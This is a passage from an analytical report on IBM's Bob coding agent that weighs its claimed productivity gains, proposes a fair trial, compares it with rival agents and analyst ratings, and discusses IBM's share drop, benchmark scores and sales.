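| Weakness | Likely effect on the claimed gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users estimate their own gains | Too high | METR's first developers felt faster when they were slower |
| IBM doesn't say who answered | Too high | People who like Bob may be more likely to use it and answer surveys about it |
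| The employer makes the tool | Too high | Staff may hesitate to criticize it |
| Instana's figure covers selected tasks | Too high for the whole job | Developers may choose tasks that suit an agent |
| IBM doesn't mention later review or repairs | Too high | Colleagues may lose some of the time that the developer saves |
| Customers compare results with forecasts | Either | Plans can include spare time, but projects also overrun |
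| Some users do jobs they would otherwise have skipped | Either | The extra work may be valuable, or hardly worth doing |
| The figures predate version 2 | Too low for Bob today | The newer version and newer models should work better |

For these reasons, the 45% figure was more likely too high than too low when IBM first published it. The survey may also have attracted Bob's keenest users, whereas METR's second trial lost many of the people who valued AI most. The true effect of a good agent could therefore lie between METR's small savings and IBM's large ones. Bob has improved since the survey, so a gain that was exaggerated in 2025 might be realistic now.

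### A trial that would settle the question

A test of Bob against no AI would run into the same problem as METR's, with many developers refusing to take part or holding back the tasks best suited to AI. It would also be of little use to most customers, who need to know whether Bob improves on the tools they already use.

A large company about to introduce Bob could test whether it makes developers more productive. If the company has 60 programming teams, it could choose 30 at random to start immediately and have the rest wait six months, with everyone keeping their existing tools. It should assign whole teams rather than individual developers, because developers review each other's code and the time one person saves can become extra work for a colleague.

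The company would record all the hours spent on each finished change, including prompting, review and later corrections. Reviewers who don't know which team used Bob would judge the quality of the code. The company would also count the faults that turn up over the following year and ask developers a few questions about how their new code works. It should keep abandoned jobs and teams that stop using Bob in the results, since leaving them out would make Bob look better.

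An outside research group should publish the plan before the trial starts, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards. The trial would have to be large, because even with more than 800 tasks, METR's two confidence intervals were 24 and 47 percentage points wide. A trial with the narrower interval could easily detect the 31% time saving implied by a 45% rise in output, but it could miss a 5% saving.

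IBM could test claims like Blue Pearl's more cheaply by having two equally experienced teams upgrade each of ten old Java applications, with only one team using Bob. An independent tester would then run the same hidden tests on both versions and compare the hours each team spent.

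## How does Bob compare with other coding agents?

Bob's clearest advantage is its tools for IBM i and mainframe code. Most of its other features are now common, so a company without IBM machines has less reason to choose it. Bob's best-known rivals are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a code editor built around AI. In May 2026, Gartner named the makers of all four as Leaders in its first ranking of enterprise coding agents, according to Virtualization Review's *AI Firms Push Cloud Giants from 'Leaders' Quadrant* (2026). IBM was not among the 12 companies ranked.

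### Bob and four rivals

| Agent | Maker | Whose models it mainly uses | Gartner's rating of the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob (hosted by IBM) | IBM | Anthropic's, Mistral's and IBM's | Not included |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Leader |
| Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI's | Leader |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub, part of Microsoft | Several companies' | Leader |
| Cursor | Cursor | Several companies' and its own | Leader |

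**Choice of models.** Like Copilot and Cursor, Bob uses models from several companies. Developers can't choose the model in Bob's hosted version, though they normally can in the other four agents.

**IBM platforms.** Any of these agents can read a COBOL file and suggest a change. Bob's packages add a database of how a company's mainframe programs fit together, a direct connection to IBM i servers, and IBM's own manuals. A company could build something similar itself and connect it to another agent through MCP.

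**Self-hosting.** In its October release, IBM contrasted Bob with "many" coding tools that require customers to send data to outside services. This is true of any agent that depends on Claude, because customers can't install Claude on their own machines. It is also true of Bob when a self-hosting customer connects it to Claude. IBM isn't the only company that offers an alternative. GitLab (2026) says its platform supports air-gapped networks and customer-hosted AI models.

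Gartner's definition of an enterprise coding agent requires controls over user access, settings and data protection, so the four Leaders presumably have them. A buyer could still compare the details, such as whether policies also cover the terminal version, since Bob's group policies don't.

Gartner says the market is moving from a fixed price per user to usage-based charges, or a mixture of the two. Bob's monthly plans, which include an allowance of Bobcoins, fit that pattern. Plans from different companies are hard to compare by price alone because each company decides how much work its unit of usage covers. A buyer would learn more by running the same few jobs in two agents.

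### What other agents also have

Gartner's lists of required and optional features are a useful check on which parts of Bob are special.

| Feature | Gartner's status | Bob's version |
|---|---|---|
| MCP support | Required | Available in all three modes |
| Human approval of changes | Required | On by default for edits and commands |
| Logs of the agent's actions | Required | Audit events for Enterprise customers |
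| Usage analytics | Required | Bobalytics |
| Custom subagents | Optional | Two built-in types |
| Reusable instructions | Optional | Skills |
| Planning in a text document first | Optional | Plan mode |
| Modernization agents | Optional | Premium Packages |
| Choice of where to run the agent | Optional | IBM's cloud or self-hosted |

Subagents and rules files are both common among coding agents. Gartner described subagents in May, before Bob's customers had them, and IBM promoted them heavily in July. Several other agents also read AGENTS.md, a rules file.

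Bob's packaged workflows are more distinctive because its workflow engine controls the order of the steps, whereas the reusable instructions that Gartner describes are text files for the model to follow.

Some early comparisons are out of date. In April, the blog post *IBM Bob vs Codex CLI* (2026) described Bob as an editor for organizations with millions of lines of old code, and Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex, as a fast local tool for developers. Bob's rebuilt terminal program has since made the two more alike. TechFinitive's verdict at the April launch was "Claude for practicality, IBM Bob for process", which still seems about right, though it was based on only a handful of opinions.

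### Anthropic as supplier and rival

Anthropic supplies models for Bob and also sells Claude Code, which does much the same job. Bob has used Claude since its October 2025 preview, when IBM's alliance with Anthropic was new. IBM doesn't compete to build the most advanced models, according to Arab News' *IBM sets out AI business blueprint with quantum in sight*.

This kind of overlap is becoming more common. In its press release on the ranking, Gartner (2026) listed "frontier model providers moving up the stack" among the forces changing the market. Companies that used to supply models to the makers of coding tools now sell their own complete agents. They argue that making both the model and the harness lets them tune each to the other and improve faster. Companies that use other companies' models argue that customers will care more about workflows, connections to their existing systems, and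 freedom to change models.

Bob can compete with other coding agents for a bank's business because the bank needs more than a model. Even if Bob and Claude Code used the same version of Claude on the bank's mainframe code, only Bob would come with Z Understand's database. IBM also sells the bank its mainframe, so it already has a contract with the bank and people who know the system. Anthropic still earns money when Bob uses Claude.

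How long this comparison holds depends partly on how quickly models improve. If Claude becomes good enough to trace calls through old code without a special database, IBM's tools will be worth less, and Claude Code will benefit at least as much as Bob. If cheaper models become good enough for most jobs, IBM benefits, because its router can send them more of the work. Virtualization Review reports that Gartner considers this question open.

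Anthropic could also raise its prices. IBM would then have to accept a lower profit or charge more Bobcoins for the same task. Or Anthropic could give Claude Code a new model before offering it to business customers. IBM has some protection, since hosted Bob also uses Mistral and Granite models and the self-hosted version supports models from Google and OpenAI. But IBM doesn't publish how much work each model does. Claude probably handles most of the difficult tasks, which would make it the hardest to replace.

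### The fall in IBM's shares

Anthropic's claims about COBOL alarmed IBM's investors two months before IBM formally launched Bob. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said in a blog post that Claude Code could automate the exploration and analysis that take up most of the effort in modernizing COBOL, so companies could finish "in quarters instead of years". IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their biggest daily drop since October 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, Reuters).

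Anthropic's post caused only part of the fall in IBM's shares that February. Bloomberg's *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* (Vlastelica, 2026) put the month's loss at 27%. On those figures, the shares had already lost about 16% that month before the post (0.73 ÷ 0.868 = 0.84). Investors had been selling software shares for months because of fears about AI. CrowdStrike and Datadog also fell on the same Monday as investors considered a new security tool from Anthropic.

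heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems* called the size of the drop surprising, and in Fortune, Oreskovic (2026), in *IBM gets a taste of the Anthropic treatment*, wrote of "vibe coding panic". Investors probably did overreact. Analyzing a program is only the start of moving it off a mainframe, because somebody still has to translate it, show that it gives the same results, and switch the business over. Better analysis can also persuade a company to stay, since a COBOL program is less of a burden once people understand it. IBM makes that case for Bob's own mainframe package, which uses AI for the same kind of analysis.

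Still, the worry had some basis, because IBM earns money from customers who find its machines hard to leave. Any good coding agent makes leaving easier, and so does Bob, which can translate COBOL into Java.

IBM's shares had an even worse day on 14 July, when they fell 25% after weak preliminary results. In *IBM三季度软件收入增长8%撑起业绩，AI咨询占比提升*, a Chinese report on IBM's later results, 鲍 (2026) writes that Krishna admitted IBM had responded poorly as customers moved spending from software to data-center equipment. That had little to do with COBOL. The shares were still down 14–15% for the year in October, but this is not good evidence of how the market judges Bob.

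### Why other benchmark scores don't cover Bob

IBM promotes Bob with surveys and customer stories and doesn't appear to have published a score for it on a standard public benchmark. ScarfBench and Vals AI's code migration tests didn't include Bob.

Claude's scores aren't a reliable substitute for Bob's, because the harness can greatly change a model's results. In ScarfBench, for example, a set of skills helped Gemini CLI get far more applications to compile with the same model. Bob has its own instructions, tools and rules for shortening long conversations, and any of these could raise or lower its score.

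Bob's benchmark score also depends on how well its router matches tasks to models, so it can't be worked out from the models' scores alone. Suppose a strong model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and a light one solves 30%. If Bob sent half the tasks to each at random, it would solve 45%. A good router would give the light model only tasks it can solve, and might come close to 60% at a much lower cost.

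IBM has impressive scores for a different agent, iSWE-Agent. IBM Research's *IBM’s software engineering agent tops the Multi-SWE-bench leaderboard for Java* describes how the agent takes a codebase and an issue, such as a bug report, and produces a patch. One part of the agent works out where the code needs to change and why, and another makes the edits. Its tools analyze the structure of Java code and are mostly read-only, whereas many other agents can freely use the command line.

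With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, iSWE-Agent resolved 33% of the benchmark's Java issues in a single run, compared with 28.9% for the previous leader, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version that used only open models resolved 31% by making several attempts at each issue. One model scored the attempts and kept the best five, and another chose one of those.

These results don't show how much IBM's harness contributed. An earlier entry scored 23.4%, but it used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different harness, so either could explain the gap. Comparing iSWE-Agent with another agent on the same model would help separate their effects.

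IBM Research's account of iSWE-Agent doesn't mention Bob. IBM may have used some of the same ideas in both, but Bob has different tools, can run commands, and normally works with a developer who can correct it. The scores also come from models released in 2025, so they are weak evidence of what any agent can do now.

A company that hosts Bob itself and has access to Claude Opus 4.8 could run a fairer test by giving Bob and Claude Code the same jobs on that model to see which harness performs better. Mishra and Sundaresan say self-hosting customers can use an existing license for a supported model, and Opus 4.8 is one of those models. The test wouldn't cover Bob's router, which the self-hosted version doesn't have yet.

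### Analysts' ratings

Omdia ranked Bob as a leader in its March 2026 comparison of AI coding tools, according to a white paper by Omdia analyst Azoff. IBM commissioned the white paper, so it was an Omdia customer within weeks of the rating, though that doesn't mean IBM paid for the rating.

According to GitLab, which Omdia also named a leader, Omdia placed 19 companies on two scales, one for what the product can do and one for strategy and execution, and sorted them into Leaders, Challengers and Prospects. For the first time, Omdia scored tools on the whole software lifecycle instead of just coding. That change would have suited IBM, which sells Bob as a tool for the whole lifecycle. GitLab published the scores it received, including 100% for breadth and 82% for core features, but Azoff doesn't give Bob's.

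Azoff also lists "hybrid/air-gapped deployment" among Bob's main differences from other tools, but IBM didn't sell that option at the time. The white paper's conclusion gives the second half of 2026 as the date for on-premises use.

Bob was not in Gartner's ranking, which came out on 20 May, eight weeks after Bob became available and three weeks after IBM announced it. It may have been too new to include, so its absence isn't a poor rating. GitLab was missing too, although it had been a Leader in Gartner's 2024 and 2025 reports on code assistants. Gartner and Omdia also judged different things. Omdia compared tools based in a code editor, while Gartner predicts that by 2027 more than 65% of teams using coding agents will treat such editors as optional.

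Gartner recommends considering AI coding agents only where a company can give them good background information and check their output automatically. Otherwise, it says, they can add rework and security risks. This advice may matter more to Bob's customers than Gartner's ranking of Bob, because many companies with old COBOL or RPG programs have few tests and would have to write some first.

IBM also received a Leader rating from the research firm IDC in 2025, but Smith's *IBM Named a Leader in the 2025 IDC MarketScape* makes clear that it was for watsonx Code Assistant, the product Bob replaced. User reviews don't establish whether Bob is better or worse than its rivals either. Gartner's review page for Bob showed an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for GitHub Copilot, but Bob had only eight ratings and Copilot had 292. One of Bob's eight ratings was a 3. If it had been a 5, Bob's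 average would have been nearly 4.4.

### Sales and customers

IBM says far more about its own staff's use of Bob than about sales. In October 2025, it told investors that more than 8,000 of its developers were using Bob. The Stack reported only 200 sign-ups from outside IBM in April, before the formal launch.

Rob Thomas, IBM's software chief, later told Arab News that uptake had been "dramatic", largely through online sales. That could well be true, but from a base of 200, even growth to a few thousand customers would be dramatic. IBM doesn't appear to have published Bob's revenue or number of paying customers.

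*IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Krishna mentioned Bob on IBM's October 2026 earnings call, mainly to say that it could now run on customers' own machines. He presented Bob as part of watsonx, one of four groups of products, so its sales would be hard to separate from the rest of IBM's results. Phil Godwin, president of the IBM reseller Clear Technologies, told Kovar that his company was having "quite a bit of success with Bob" among customers with older IBM Power servers, the machines that run IBM i. Godwin profits from those sales, but his account fits the view that Bob sells best where IBM's platform tools matter.

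IBM's overall results are a poor measure of Bob's success, because Bob could become a substantial product among coding agents and still make little difference to IBM's total sales. Software revenue rose 8% in the third quarter, to $7.8 billion. To supply 1% of that, Bob would need about 130,000 subscribers on its $200-a-month Ultra plan. Those subscribers would pay $312 million a year, or roughly 3% of the coding-agent market, which Gartner put at $9.8–11 billion in April.
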